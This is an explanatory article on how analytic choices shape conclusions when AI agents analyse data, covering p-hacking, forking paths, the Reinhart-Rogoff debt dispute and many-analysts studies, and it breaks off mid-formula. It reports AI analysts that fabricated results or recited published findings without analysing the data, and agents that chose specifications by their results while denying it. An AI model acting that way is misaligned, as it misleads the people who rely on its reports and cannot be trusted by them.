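# Analytic choices a reader cannot verify when an AI analyses supplied data

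## What an AI data analyst decides and what its reader can check

An AI analyst is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with tools to open a data file and write and run code on it. It then reports a conclusion in words. People use these systems for work that statisticians, economists or finance colleagues used to do. An analytic choice is a point in the analysis where more than one option is reasonable, and most analyses have many of them. Different choices can lead to different answers from the same data. Someone who reads only the answer seldom learns which choices produced it or why the analyst made them. Researchers worried about this problem in human work long before language models existed, and most of the concepts used to discuss it come from their research.

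Take a manager at an online shop that raised its prices by 8 percent on 1 March in most of the regions it serves. She gives an AI analyst a file of customer records and asks whether the price change reduced sales. A few minutes later she has her answer: the price increase reduced sales by 4.1 percent (p = 0.03). The case is invented, but anyone who has worked with sales data will recognise the decisions behind that sentence:

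- what counts as sales: units, orders or revenue. If units fell by 4.1 percent at a price 8 percent higher, revenue rose by about 3.6 percent, so the answer to her question flips with the measure;
- which records to drop, such as duplicate accounts, refunded orders, staff purchases, or a few wholesale buyers with very large orders. A rule that removes records, groups or periods is an exclusion;
- what to do with records that lack a date or a region;
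- which weeks to look at, and whether to leave out the end of February, when some customers may have bought early to avoid the new price;
- what to compare those weeks with: the weeks before, the same weeks a year earlier, or the regions where the price stayed put;
- which other influences to adjust for, for instance advertising or the mix of new and old customers;
- which statistical model to fit, and whether fifty orders from one customer count as fifty pieces of evidence or as one customer's habit;
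- how to word the outcome: "reduced", "may have reduced", or "no clear evidence of a reduction".

Even with two options at each of these eight points, there are 256 ways to get from the file to a sentence. The manager did not ask for any of these choices and will probably hear about two or three of them.

### How much people hand over

A coding agent is a language-model system that reads files and writes and runs code, and an AI analyst is a coding agent used to analyse data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how a session with an AI analyst usually runs. A researcher puts the data in a folder, starts the agent and states the question. The instructions may contain a full research design or amount to "find me something interesting". The agent then inspects the data, writes code, runs some preliminary analyses and revises them. By the time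 it settles on an estimate to report, it has usually seen the data and several results.

An AI analyst may have many decisions to make even when the question is precise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They left everything else to the analysts: data cleaning, variable transformations, missing data, control variables, model form and estimation method. Each analyst worked alone for up to an hour and submitted its code with a written report.

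In everyday use, people keep more control, though mostly over the broad plan. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions (what code to write, which commands to run). Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Most of these sessions were software work, and a language model classified the decisions, so the split is a rough guide at best to data analysis. In an analysis, how to treat a refund or a blank region looks like a detail of execution, yet it can change the answer.

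The best figures on how many people delegate analysis to AI come from academic research. For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Twenty percent used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 4 percent in education. Of the agent users, 97 percent had AI write code for analysing quantitative data. The sample was not representative. The invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably drew people already curious about the tools, and Anthropic sells one of those tools. But the survey counted only agents that run in a command line, so it missed researchers who work through a desktop app.

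Evidence on business is patchier. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a July 2026 survey that asked 1,106 employed US adults whether AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis came first among the ten tasks listed, at 7.1 percent. *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), also places data analysis among the tasks with the highest AI adoption in the US economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, most commonly for writing, document analysis and information search. Using AI for a task can mean asking a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula or handing over the whole file, so the Epoch AI question comes closest to the manager's situation. The trend is fairly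 clearly upward, as writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to about 20 percent of the Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

### What the numbers in the answer mean

The manager's answer contains two numbers, and a fuller report would contain a few more.

The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. Here it might be the percentage difference between the units existing customers bought in the eight weeks after 1 March and the units they would have bought at the old price. Nobody can observe the second amount, so the analyst needs something to compare with. The manager's question did not specify an estimand. Bertran and colleagues specified one for their analysts because two analyses can seem to disagree when they answer different questions, such as one about units and one about revenue.

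The estimate is the number the code produces from the data, here −4.1 percent. Its standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the same analysis were repeated on fresh samples of customers. If the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −7.8 to −0.4 percent. This interval accounts for chance differences between samples, but not for how much the estimate would have changed if the analyst had dropped the wholesale buyers or picked other weeks.

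The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give an estimate at least this far from zero if the price change had no effect and the model's assumptions held. The estimate is 4.1 / 1.9 ≈ 2.2 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time, so p = 0.03. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. People very often misread the p-value as the probability that the price change had no effect.

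A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, from the records included to the statistical test used. Every estimate, standard error and p-value comes from one specification. The verdict is the plain-language answer drawn from these results, here "reduced sales".

### Four questions a reader may ask

Someone who wants to know whether to rely on the manager's answer can ask four different things:

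1. Does the number follow from the code?
2. Does the code match the written account of the method?
3. Is the method defensible?
4. Would the analyst have chosen the same method if the result had been different?

Someone can check that the number follows from the code by running the code again on the same data and comparing the output. This takes little effort, and AI has reduced it further. Tucker (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and Codex and found that both could reproduce a large share of published findings from the original data and code. The check is worth doing because, in pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some AI analysts write confident reports of invented results, and others repeat a well-known study's published findings from memory without analysing the file. The researchers therefore had a second model read the full record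 of every session to confirm that the numbers in the report came from a computation.

Checking that the code matches the written account takes longer, because somebody has to read the code. A report may state that the analysis leaves out refunded orders. If the code removes rows marked "refund" but the file marks them "REFUNDED", the program runs without an error message and removes nothing. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, call this a silent failure: the script runs but returns a wrong value. In a loud failure, the script breaks down or leaves out results. They found that agents eliminated almost all of the loud failures seen with chatbots, but only about half of the silent ones. A successful run therefore does not reveal most of the remaining errors.

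A method is defensible when it has no error that a competent reviewer would call disqualifying. To judge that, the reviewer must know statistics and something about online shops. For example, comparing March with December would wrongly attribute the drop in sales after Christmas to the price. This check takes the most work of those so far, and passing it is only limited evidence for the chosen specification, since many others can pass too. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, examined the rules that roughly 30 psychology articles used to discard reaction times that were too fast or too slow. "Too fast" meant the fastest 2.5 percent in one case and anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds in others. The cut-offs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and there were also several rules based on standard deviations. None of these rules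 is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them.

A reader still cannot check whether the analyst would have chosen the same method if the result had been different. Suppose two AI analysts are given the manager's file. One drops the wholesale buyers at the start because their orders follow yearly contracts, and would have done so whatever the result. The other runs the analysis both ways, gets p = 0.20 with the wholesale buyers and p = 0.03 without them, and keeps the second version, giving the yearly contracts as its reason. Both hand in the same code, the same number and the same sound justification. A reader could rerun the code, go through it line by line and consult a retail expert, and still be unable to tell the two analysts apart.

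They are not equally good evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues put the difference formally. Write q for an analysis, p_q for its p-value and α for the threshold, say 0.05. If the analyst fixes q before looking at the data, and the true effect is zero, a valid p-value satisfies

Pr(p_q ≤ α) ≤ α,

so that at most 5 percent of such analyses give a false alarm. If the analyst picks q after looking, the reader needs a different probability:

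Pr(p_q ≤ α | Q = q),

where Q is the analysis that the analyst ends up choosing. Nothing keeps this one below α. In the extreme case an analyst reports a certain specification only when its p-value is under 0.05. Whoever sees that specification then sees a significant result every time, whether or not prices matter at all. In a milder example from the same paper, an agent looks into the effect of a minimum wage and may focus on teenagers or on adults. If it picks teenagers because their jobs seem to have responded more, the p-value for teenagers overstates the evidence, even though the agent ran the test correctly and described it accurately.

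The choice depended on the result if the analyst would have chosen differently with other data. A reader cannot verify this, because the finished report, code and data show only what the analyst did with these data. An investigator can still look into it by resetting the AI analyst and running it again on altered data, as Gunsilius and colleagues do. They found agents that selected strongly on results while claiming not to, so the analyst's own word is weak evidence by comparison. A complete record of the session helps more, since it would show the second analyst running both versions. But even if the record contains only one test, the analyst might have chosen a different one had the data been different.

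### Choices that depend on the data without any search

Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, which control variables to include, and whether to combine or transform measures. To show what this flexibility can produce, they had 20 students listen either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was younger by date of birth, at 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a listener's age, but the participants were real and the statistical tests legitimate. The absurd result came from flexibility that an ordinary article would not have disclosed.

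Specification search means trying several specifications and letting their results influence which one to report. It is usually called p-hacking when the aim is a significant result, and each further attempt raises the chance that some test comes out significant by luck. Simmons and colleagues thought this could happen without bad intentions, simply because the right decision is often unclear and the researcher would like to find something.

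Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a p-value can be misleading even if the researcher never searched through several tests. In their notation, y is the data, φ the set of analytic choices and T the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ), and the p-value keeps its meaning. A researcher who goes fishing computes many tests and reports the best. In an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), the researcher runs only one test, but the choices depend on the data, and other data would have led to another test. Gelman and Loken believed that this case is common. Researchers in this position can truthfully deny fishing, but they then wrongly conclude that their p-values are valid.

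Gelman and Loken's fullest example is a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts. Beall and Tracy insisted that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. Even so, the hypothesis left many choices open. A pattern that appeared only for pink, or only for red, would have fitted the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. With different data, Beall and Tracy could have used that second rule and honestly said they were following the literature, without ever feeling that they had made a choice.

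Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to accept questions about what they would have done with different data, because a p-value is itself a statement about data nobody had. This is their reply to the objection that it is unfair to fault people for such hypothetical choices. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that other data would have led to another paper and adds that a paper should report what it found. They think this position is fair but that it gives up the claim that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

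The same applies to an AI analyst. If it plots the manager's file, notices a strange peak at the end of February and drops that week, it has made a choice of the φ(y) kind, possibly for an excellent reason. The session record will show one test and no search through other analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues also argue that when any coding agent inspects the data before choosing the analysis, that is enough to invalidate the guarantee behind the p-value.

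How much this matters depends on the data. Gelman and Loken were writing about small, noisy studies, and they expected little trouble where samples are large, measurement is good and real differences are big. A shop with many thousands of customers has at least the large sample, which shrinks the standard error and so the size of the patterns that chance is likely to produce. But a large sample doesn't reduce the gap between the result of comparing March with February and the result of comparing it with the previous March.

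## How exclusions, measures and models change an answer

An analytic choice can change the estimate, its standard error, or both. Dropping records, redefining a variable or picking another comparison usually changes both. Using a different formula for the standard error changes the p-value but not the estimate. The choices below are in roughly the order an analyst makes them, and each one limits the effect that later ones can have.

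### Which records stay in

An exclusion does most damage, or most good, when the unusual records all sit in one of the groups that the analyst compares. Here is an invented dataset with the units that sixteen customers of the online shop ordered in March, eight of them in regions where the price rose and eight where it did not:

- price rose: 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 38
- price unchanged: 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10

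With everyone included, customers facing the higher price ordered 80 / 8 = 10 units on average and the others ordered 64 / 8 = 8, so the higher price seems to go with 25 percent more sales. The analyst then applies an ordinary outlier rule, dropping any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The sixteen values have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 7.9, so the cut-off is about 32.7. This removes one customer, who faced the higher price and ordered 38 units. The remaining seven in that group ordered 42 / 7 = 6 units on average, so the higher price now seems to go with 25 percent fewer sales.

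The p-value also changes, because one huge order makes the average very uncertain. With the big buyer included, the difference of +2 has a standard error of about 4 and a p-value of about 0.6. Without that buyer, the difference of −2 has a standard error of about 0.7 and a p-value of about 0.01.

Both versions are defensible because "Did the price change reduce sales?" doesn't specify the estimand. If the manager wants to know what happened to the shop's total sales, the 38 units belong in the analysis. If she wants to know how ordinary shoppers react to a higher price, a wholesale contract from last year has little relevance. The analyst could also avoid having to justify an exclusion by keeping all sixteen customers and comparing medians, which are 6 and 8, a difference of −2.

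Many statistical programs silently leave out any row with a blank in a variable the model uses, so an analyst can exclude data without deciding to. If the region field is blank mostly for people who order by phone, the result describes everybody else. The analyst can instead fill the gaps with predicted values, which keeps the phone customers but relies on guesses about their regions. It is hard to call either option wrong without knowing why the fields are blank.

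### How the analyst builds a measure

Even after the analyst has chosen to measure units rather than revenue, "the change in sales" can mean several things. Suppose one customer goes from 1 unit to 2 and another from 100 units to 80. Total sales fall from 101 to 82, or by 19 percent, but the average of the two customers' percentage changes is (100 − 20) / 2 = +40 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the shop's total sales. The second describes a typical customer and gives both customers equal weight, even though one bought 1 more unit and the other bought 20 fewer.

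Analysts also divide continuous quantities into bands, such as light and heavy buyers, and combine several measures into a score. The question seldom determines the boundaries of the bands or which measures go into the score. Moving a boundary shifts some records from one band to another and so changes the average of each. This hardly matters when both bands hold many records, but it can matter a great deal when one holds only a few.

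### What the analyst compares and adjusts for

A before-and-after comparison needs an estimate of what sales would have been without the price change, and the model supplies it. Suppose weekly sales before March were 100, 102, 104 and 106, and sales in the week after the change were 106. If the model uses the earlier average, 103, the estimated effect is about +3 percent. If it continues the upward trend to 108, the estimated effect is about −2 percent. Four weeks are too few to distinguish growth from chance variation, so an analyst could defend either model.

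Adding a control variable can reverse a sign too. In this second invented dataset, the shop compares 100 customers in regions where the price rose with 100 where it did not, and it knows which of them are regulars:

| | Price rose | Price unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 80 customers, 9 units each | 20 customers, 10 units each | −1 |
| New customers | 20 customers, 3 units each | 80 customers, 4 units each | −1 |
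| Everyone | 7.8 units each | 5.2 units each | +2.6 |

The bottom row comes from (80 × 9 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 7.8 and (20 × 10 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.2. Without a control for customer type, the estimate is +2.6 units per customer. Controlling for customer type means comparing regulars with regulars and newcomers with newcomers, which gives an estimate of −1. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because regulars buy more at either price and the regions with the price rise have more of them.

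Controlling for whether a customer is a regular is right if the shop labelled its customers in January. The price change can't have affected those labels, and an analysis without the control would attribute the effects of regulars' habits to the price change. But if the shop counts as regulars the customers who ordered often in March and April, the price change may have affected who became a regular, and the control would then remove part of the effect the manager asked about. The file may have a "regular" column but no record of when the shop filled it in. An AI analyst that has only the file must guess, and readers of its report may not realise that it did.

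Researchers have more freedom to choose controls in a randomised experiment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a control serves mainly to reduce noise, and researchers can reasonably include it or not. Simmons and colleagues used this freedom in their Beatles experiment. The p-value was 0.040 with a control for father's age and 0.33 without it, when the two groups' average ages were 20.3 and 21.2. The fuller account of the experiment also includes details missing from the short one. There were 34 students and a third song, the researchers checked the results after about every ten participants, and they had asked about mother's age, political orientation and the square root of 100, among other things. Readers who saw only father's age could not tell how many other controls had been available.

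### How much each record counts, and how sure the result is

Every average uses weights, even if the analyst never thinks about them. Suppose sales fell by 2 percent in a region with 1,000 customers and by 20 percent in one with 10. The average fall is 11 percent if regions count equally and 2.2 percent if customers do. Weighting regions equally keeps one large, unusual region from dominating the average, but it also gives 10 customers as much influence as 1,000. Either choice can be sensible, depending on whether the question is about regions or customers.

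The last step is the standard error. The manager's estimate was −4.1 percent with a standard error of 1.9. Suppose the analyst got that standard error by treating each order as a separate piece of evidence. Orders from the same customer resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of orders from strangers. If every customer places m orders, all at the same price, and the orders of one customer have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

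1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five orders each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The estimate stays at −4.1 percent, but its standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.8, from 1.9 to about 2.5, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

Ignoring the resemblance altogether would be an error, but how far to account for it is less clear. The shop set its prices region by region, so an analyst can argue that regions, not customers, are the separate pieces of evidence. Treating them that way usually widens the interval further. The analyst may also use a one-sided test, which treats only a fall in sales as evidence. If the estimate is in the expected direction, this halves the p-value from 0.08 to 0.04. The test is legitimate if the analyst chose the direction beforehand, but again a reader can't see whether that happened.

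### The Reinhart and Rogoff debt case

Economists have publicly disputed nearly all of these choices in a result that governments were using. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) examined whether countries with high public debt grow more slowly. They used data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four bands by the ratio of debt to GDP, a country's annual output. Mean growth was 4.1 percent a year with debt under 30 percent of GDP, 2.8 percent in both middle bands, and −0.1 percent with debt above 90 percent. Median growth in the top band was 1.6 percent, which the paper described as roughly one percentage point lower than in the other bands.

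Politicians took up the finding quickly. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that it was the only evidence on debt and growth in Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. The plan cited "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90 percent has a significant negative effect on growth. George Osborne, then head of the UK Treasury, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the work often, and Reinhart presented it to the House Budget Committee in 2011. This account comes from critics of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper, and a citation doesn't show that a policy would have been different without it. Reinhart and Rogoff later pointed out that they had never advised Ryan and that President Obama's economic advisers had also used their work.

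Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the averages and kept failing. His teacher Robert Pollin at first assumed that the student had to be wrong, as the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) recounts. The public data files did not show which series, years and methods lay behind the result. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent over their working spreadsheet, and with it Herndon and colleagues could come very close to the published numbers. Their own calculation put mean growth above 90 percent debt at 2.2 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in the band below. They found these reasons for the difference:

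- a spreadsheet error. A formula averaged 15 rows where there were 20 countries, so the first five in the alphabet dropped out. In the top band that removed 25 years of Belgian data;
- excluded country-years. The calculation left out Australia and Canada for 1946–50 and New Zealand for 1946–49, 14 years in all, each with debt above 90 percent;
- weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged the years of each country and then averaged the countries, so that every country counted equally however many years it had spent in the band. Herndon and colleagues counted every year equally;
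- a copying slip, which turned New Zealand's −7.6 percent into −7.9.

They then recomputed the top band with every combination of the main three:

| What the calculation includes | Mean growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weights only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
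| Spreadsheet error and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The error and the two choices each lower growth by 0.3 points on their own. Excluding the years and weighting by country together lower it by 1.9 points because of New Zealand. Its growth was 7.7, 11.9, −9.9 and 10.8 percent in the four excluded years and −7.6 percent in 1951, an average of 2.6 percent over all five. Excluding the four years leaves only 1951, which under country weights counts as much as Britain's 19 years at an average of 2.4 percent and makes up a seventh of the published figure. The other six countries in that calculation average 1.2 percent.

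Because the parts interact, any split of the 2.3-point gap depends on the order in which one adds them. Averaged over all six possible orders, the contributions from the table are about 0.3 points for the spreadsheet error, 0.9 for the excluded years and 1.0 for the weighting, plus 0.1 for the copying slip. The mistakes anyone could have confirmed by checking the spreadsheet therefore explain about a sixth of the gap. Correcting only those would have made growth in the top band positive instead of negative, but would have left most of the drop in place, from 3.0 percent in the 60–90 band to 0.3 percent above it.

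Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error at once and defended the rest of their analysis. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they said they had only just added the New Zealand data for the years around the war and had not yet checked its quality. They weighted every country equally because otherwise Greece and Japan, with their long spells of high debt, would dominate the result. A longer reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), mentions that they also left out Spain in the 1960s because sources conflicted. Spain then had low debt and growth above 6 percent, so including it would have strengthened their case. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, adds that the standard source for New Zealand's early post-war growth probably also contained a transcription error.

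Their critics still objected, because Reinhart and Rogoff had kept the United States for 1946–49, when its economy shrank in three of the four years, while dropping three countries that had mostly been growing. The 2010 paper did not mention these exclusions or justify its weights. Herndon and colleagues did concede that successive years in one country are related, like several orders from one customer, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year in New Zealand.

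The authors' explanation for the missing years is plausible, and the Spanish omission counts against the idea that they dropped whatever didn't suit them. Equal weights for countries are also defensible. But it is hard to defend publishing a headline average that depends so heavily on one year in one country without telling the reader. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers who eliminate observations to also report the result with those observations included. Here that would have meant printing 1.4 percent next to −0.1, even with the spreadsheet error uncorrected.

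Reinhart and Rogoff also insisted that they had always relied on the median, which is less sensitive to extreme years. Their original medians were 2.9 percent in the 60–90 percent debt band and 1.6 percent above it. Their *Errata*, published in May 2013, put the median above 90 percent debt at 2.5 percent, even with their preferred country weights, as Herndon and colleagues point out. The correction reduced the gap between the two bands from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4.

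The choice of debt bands and years also affected the result. Herndon and colleagues divided the top band and found mean growth of 2.4 percent for debt between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent beyond that, a gradual decline where the original had a sharp drop. Rogoff acknowledges that drawing such bands takes "arbitrary judgments". When the data are restricted to 2000–2009, growth is higher above the 90 percent line (1.7 percent) than in the band below it (1.3 percent), but only four countries had debt that high in those years, and the difference is well within the statistical noise.

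Both sides still support a weaker finding, that average growth is lower at high debt, by about one percentage point in the critics' figures. Reinhart and Rogoff argue that one point is a lot because periods of high debt last 23 years on average. Neither side's averages can show that the debt caused the slow growth, since a recession also raises the ratio of debt to GDP. Rogoff says that the 2010 paper made no causal claim, though it used the phrase "effect of debt on growth".

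### What searching does to a p-value

The debt dispute was about averages, not p-values. When an analyst searches for a specification that gives a significant result, it is possible to calculate how misleading the p-value becomes.

If the true effect is zero, a single test at the 5 percent level stays quiet with probability 0.95, and k independent tests all stay quiet with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × … , or 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

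1 − 0.95^k.

This comes to 23 percent for 5 tests and 64 percent for 20.

Different specifications for the same data are not independent. Dropping three wholesale buyers from a file of thousands leaves nearly the same customers in the analysis, so an estimate that is low by chance with them will probably be low without them too. Correlated tests tend to produce false alarms on the same datasets, so fewer datasets produce any. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5 percent for two identical tests, compared with 9.75 percent for two independent ones. For the 256 specifications of the manager's question, the formula for independent tests gives a practically certain false alarm. The real chance is lower, and finding it takes a simulation.

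Simmons and colleagues ran simulations of this kind for experiments with 20 people per group. They drew all the data from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a false alarm, and repeated each scenario 15,000 times. The table shows how often at least one of the available tests had p < 0.05:

| What the researcher is free to do | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
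| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the three tests in the top row were independent, their combined false-positive rate would be 14.3 percent. The rate was 9.5 percent because the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 and the third test used their average. A researcher who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there, even though none of the four looks serious alone. A stricter threshold of p < 0.01 reduced the combined rate, but only to 21.5 percent.

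An AI analyst given a finished file can choose the week in which the data end. Trying one closing week after another has much the same effect as testing repeatedly while data are being collected. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues started with 10 people per group, tested again after adding one person to each, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. They got a false alarm 22 percent of the time.

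In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn wrote that researchers had always known such practices were wrong, but in the way that jaywalking is wrong. The simulations convinced the three that the practices were closer to bank robbery. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) describes how others cited the 2011 paper as a sign that a large share of published psychology might be false. The simulations can't establish that, because the 61 percent applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms when there is no effect to find. How many published findings are false also depends on how often researchers study real effects and how much of this freedom they use.

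## What happens when many people analyse the same data

The simulations by Simmons and colleagues show how far one researcher could move a result by trying several analyses. They don't show how much researchers' results differ when nobody is trying to move them. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and the same question, then compare the answers. Ordinary studies differ partly because they observe different people, but these teams all have data on the same people, and teams that make exactly the same choices get the same numbers. The spread of results across teams, called dispersion, therefore comes from the teams' choices, their mistakes and how they read the question.

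### Referees and red cards

In the best-known example, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches they had shared and the red cards the player got in them. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs, on a five-point scale from very light to very dark.

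The 61 analysts volunteered after the organisers advertised the project on Twitter, academic blogs and by word of mouth. Of these, 62 percent had a PhD and 39 percent had published at least one article on methods or statistics. The analysts had to decide, for example, whether to treat each red card as a separate piece of evidence, how to allow for strict referees, and whether to adjust for a player's position or league. After a first round they commented on one another's approaches, and each team could revise its own before submitting a final result.

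The results are odds ratios. The odds of a red card are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and the odds ratio divides the odds for players with the darkest skin rating by the odds for those with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 29 estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players got a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches (an invented figure), the darkest-skinned players would get one in 3.6 of every 1,000 matches according to the lowest estimate, 5.2 according to the median and 11.6 according to the highest.

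Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. No team found a significant effect in the other direction, as the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out. The 20 to 9 split exaggerates the disagreement, because two teams with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 would be counted on opposite sides despite having nearly the same evidence. The range of odds ratios also has a weakness, because each end depends on a single team. But a football association that wants to know how large its problem is would get quite different advice from different teams.

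The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise, nor their beliefs about the hypothesis, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread in results.

### Brain scans and immigration

Brain imaging gives analysts even more to decide, because they have to process the raw scans, for instance to correct for head movement, before they can test anything. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams received scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular brain region showed significant activity linked to some feature of the decisions. The organisers offered already processed scans, but teams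 could start from the raw files instead. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in research practice, reports that no two teams processed the scans in the same way, and that this affected both their results and their conclusions.

The study with the widest disagreement tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams and reported the results in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether their government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and pensions. Every team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis.

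Most teams submitted several models. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) count 1,253 models from 71 teams, with effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. For a comparison with AI agents, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, drew 20 of the 73 human teams at random. With each team weighted equally, the 95 percent confidence interval included zero in 58.5 percent of the models, while 22.1 percent showed a significant negative effect and 19.4 percent a significant positive one. The red-card teams disagreed about whether there was an effect, and the immigration teams also disagreed about its direction.

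Breznau and colleagues recorded in detail what each team did, including 103 decisions that more than one team made, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which type of regression to run. No two teams made the same major decisions. No single decision explained much of the variation in the estimates, but choices can matter mainly in combination, as the excluded years and the country weights did in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt averages. Borjas and Breznau report that in a later simulation of all possible choices in the immigration data, single choices also explained little, while combinations of them explained much of the meaningful variation. A reader who goes through a methods section one choice at a time, asking whether each could have changed the answer, can therefore miss the effect of several choices together.

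### Nonstandard errors

In a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), 164 teams tested six hypotheses about the quality of financial markets on shared data. Gao and Xiao report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) that the estimates varied across teams roughly as much as one would expect from the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation across teams the nonstandard error. It describes how much an estimate would change if a new analyst took the same sample, whereas the standard error describes how much it would change if a new sample were drawn.

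The shop manager's estimate, −4.1 percent with a standard error of 1.9, shows what this could mean for a single report. Suppose the nonstandard error, measured as the standard deviation across analysts, is also 1.9. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add up, and the total is

√(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7.

The 95 percent interval then runs from about −9.4 to +1.2 percent, which includes zero, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to about 0.13. This is only an illustration, because it treats her analyst as a random draw from a population of analysts whose estimates centre on the right answer, and nobody can guarantee that.

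The manager could not do this calculation herself, because she has no way to get the second number. An analyst can work out a standard error from the file and the chosen model, but the nonstandard error depends on what other analysts would have done. According to Gao and Xiao, measuring it for those six finance hypotheses took 343 researchers and about 27 person-years. The amount of work involved is one reason researchers have started to run such studies with AI agents.

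With many analysts it is tempting to treat their average as the answer. If n analysts choose independently, averaging shrinks the nonstandard part of the error, and the total becomes

√(SE² + NSE²/n),

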